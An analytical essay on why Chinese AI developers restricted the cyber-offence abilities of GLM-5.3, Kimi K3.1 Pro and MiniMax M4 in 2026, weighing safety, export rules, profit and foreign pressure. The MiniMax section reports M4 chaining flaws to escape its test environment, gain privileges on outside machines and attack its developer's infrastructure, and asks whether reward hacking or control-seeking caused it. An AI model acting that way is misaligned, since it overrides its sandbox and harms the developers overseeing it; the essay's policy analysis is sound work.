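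The two weeks of early access may have achieved little. By the day of the announcement, Z.AI's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, some in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Early access gave defenders some time to repair flaws like these, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install an update. GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a well-equipped attacker who already had the older weights could have tried to train similar skills into them without waiting.

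Z.AI announced protections with the model, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. These hosted safeguards did not come with the weights, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the published model. Anthropic, a competitor, later argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Z.AI had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

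*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.AI's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations have to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.AI delayed the public release by two weeks because of what it found, but the public eventually received the same model, apart from any improvements made in that time.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

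When Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the exercises used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures.

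The filtered model solved about a tenth fewer tasks, and its failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. It was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot AI slowed the growth of a dangerous ability without reversing it. The result suggests that filtering can modestly limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, a question Casper and colleagues had left open.

Moonshot AI also came closer than Z.AI to stating a rule. It wants its downloadable models to stay within what it calls the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. Because that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot AI could still publish the best downloadable hacking model if some closed model was at least as good. DeepSeek's later policy is stricter on this point, because it requires a documented safety margin even for a model that only equals the leading closed ones.

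Moonshot AI's aim does not amount to a published threshold that triggered the decision. The company announced the aim together with the model, long after it must have chosen the training data, and did not specify which tests define the frontier. Its internal score of 81.0% can't show how the model compares with the frontier, because no other company's models have a published score on the same test.

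In Z.AI's August comparison, Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks on the six-hour version of ExploitGym, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293. Given that gap, even an unfiltered successor to K3 might not have reached the frontier by October. Either Moonshot AI was more cautious than its stated aim required, or the unfiltered version had improved enormously on K3.

Before these curbs, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had also published results for Kimi K3 while its weights were still unavailable, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI could expect similar scrutiny of its next model.

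### What MiniMax held back from M4

MiniMax restricted some abilities of its flagship M4 in the public version and will offer them separately to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions". Ma (2026) reports this in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

MiniMax was unusually open about its findings on M4. During testing and training, the model broke modern encryption schemes that had passed expert review and had no publicly known weakness. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also combined several flaws to escape from its test environment, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences as a result.

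This last finding concerns more than misuse. A model that attacks its developer's systems during training may have done so because the exercise rewarded it for breaking in, which would be closer to an accident than to an attempt to gain control. MiniMax is not known to have explained which was true of M4. Under the frameworks from Concordia AI and its partners, the distinction would affect whether testers should examine the model's hacking ability, its tendencies or both.

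M4 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer both reporting an alarming result and limiting a release. MiniMax still has no published framework, so no published threshold can have triggered the decision. The limit would be much easier to undo if the company only taught the public version to refuse than if it removed the abilities.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Much less is on record for the three largest companies. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, but it is not known to have given a safety reason, and wanting customers to pay for its hosted service would also explain the decision. In June, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' misaligned tendencies than its Chinese peers did. Under the four-part distinction, Alibaba has tested its models and published some results, but nobody has shown that the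 results affected a release.

Ma mentions that Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse, but doesn't describe them. ByteDance has a new safety department, which may test a great deal and recommend delays that the public never hears about. Outsiders cannot point to a published threshold at any of these companies, or to a model that one of them held back because it was dangerous.

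### Did Beijing's export rules cause the restraint?

Companies have reasons to sound responsible, so their own explanations for the limits on GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and M4 are not conclusive. State policy is the most serious alternative explanation.

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of security flaws. It would also restrict large models that meet any one of several conditions. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists these as training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 and the 2.7-trillion-parameter M4 both exceed the parameter threshold.

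Moonshot AI announced its curbs eight days after the draft came out, which is too little time to filter the data for a model of that size and train it, so the published draft cannot have been the cause. But companies knew about the plans much earlier. RANE (2026) relays a Reuters report of 7 July that officials had been meeting AI companies to discuss export limits, possibly including limits on open-weight models. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, dates the start of work on the draft to the first half of the year and describes consultations with leading companies. Both Z.AI and Moonshot AI could have acted with the coming rules in mind.

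The rules restrict open weights much less than the dates might suggest. According to 玉渊谭天, companies that publish their technology openly would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as they report the release. 荣 adds that the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain. Access through a website or API is also exempt, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that officials want oversight mainly when a company transfers a model or installs it on servers abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration by 22 October and gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing.

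A company worried only about the size limits would therefore have little reason to delay releasing its weights. If anything, the draft favours open models, because a closed model above the limits needs a licence before a foreign customer can install it, while an open one is cleared almost automatically. However, a model that writes working attacks might be banned under the entries on malicious code and flaw discovery, and an exporter cannot get a licence for a banned technology. That would give Moonshot AI a legal reason to weaken its model's ability to write such attacks, as it did.

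The export explanation fits M4 best. MiniMax limited the restricted abilities to domestic institutions. If misuse had been its only concern, it could also have offered them to trusted laboratories abroad, including the foreign maintainers of the software in which M4 found flaws. The limit could have an innocent explanation, since a Chinese company can check a Chinese university more easily than a foreign one. But a tool that breaks previously unbroken encryption is also valuable to a government, and keeping it in China serves national advantage as well as safety.

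In July, Xi Jinping called for openness and, in the same speech, for AI to remain secure and controllable. Tech Policy Press interprets this to mean that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting developers release open models while making clear that it could stop them. Developers therefore have reason to keep publishing while showing that they can withhold something.

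### Sales and foreign pressure

Commercial advantage explains some delays in publishing weights, because other companies can't host a model at a lower price without them. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot AI attached a restrictive licence when it published Kimi K3. A warning about danger is also good publicity. At launch, Z.AI announced that its model was too capable to publish immediately and that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws.

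Profit doesn't explain Moonshot AI's filtering well, though. Security companies pay for models that find flaws, and the filtering lowered the score on Moonshot's own test by almost ten points. Keeping that ability would have given the company an even better advertisement.

Pressure from abroad probably contributed too. The United States had briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest hacking models in June. Fortune (2026) reports that US officials were discussing how to make open models less attractive, and that Anthropic had accused several Chinese developers, including Z.AI and Moonshot AI, of training on its models' outputs without permission. A Chinese company that gave away similar hacking abilities without any precaution would have strengthened the case for restrictions on its products. This pressure would favour visible measures that require little of a developer, such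 as a two-week delay, over retraining a model.

| Explanation | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, as a reason for the limit | Plausible: vetted defenders came first, though briefly | Strongest case: the company gave up a useful ability | Plausible: the tests had found serious dangers |
| Export rules | Possible: officials were already consulting companies | Possible: the draft covers malicious code | Strong: only domestic institutions get full access |
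| Commercial advantage | Explains the publicity better than the restricted access | Weak | Possible: special access can be sold |
| Foreign pressure | Plausible | Plausible | Weak |

These motives can also work together. A manager worried about hackers will find it easier to persuade colleagues if a regulator is worried too, and readers can't tell from the public record which argument persuaded them.

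All three limits concern cyber offence, which is evidence that safety frameworks were not the main cause. The Chinese frameworks also cover biological harm, manipulation and loss of control, and most of the models that Shanghai AI Lab tested in 2025 were already in the yellow zone for persuasion. However, no Chinese developer is known to have held back a model because of persuasion risk.

Cyber offence may be where models improved fastest and where test results are clearest. Chinese officials were also drafting export rules in this area, and American officials were already restricting models. A release delayed over biological risks, with no export rule pending and no impressive score to advertise, would be much better evidence that a company was acting on safety grounds.
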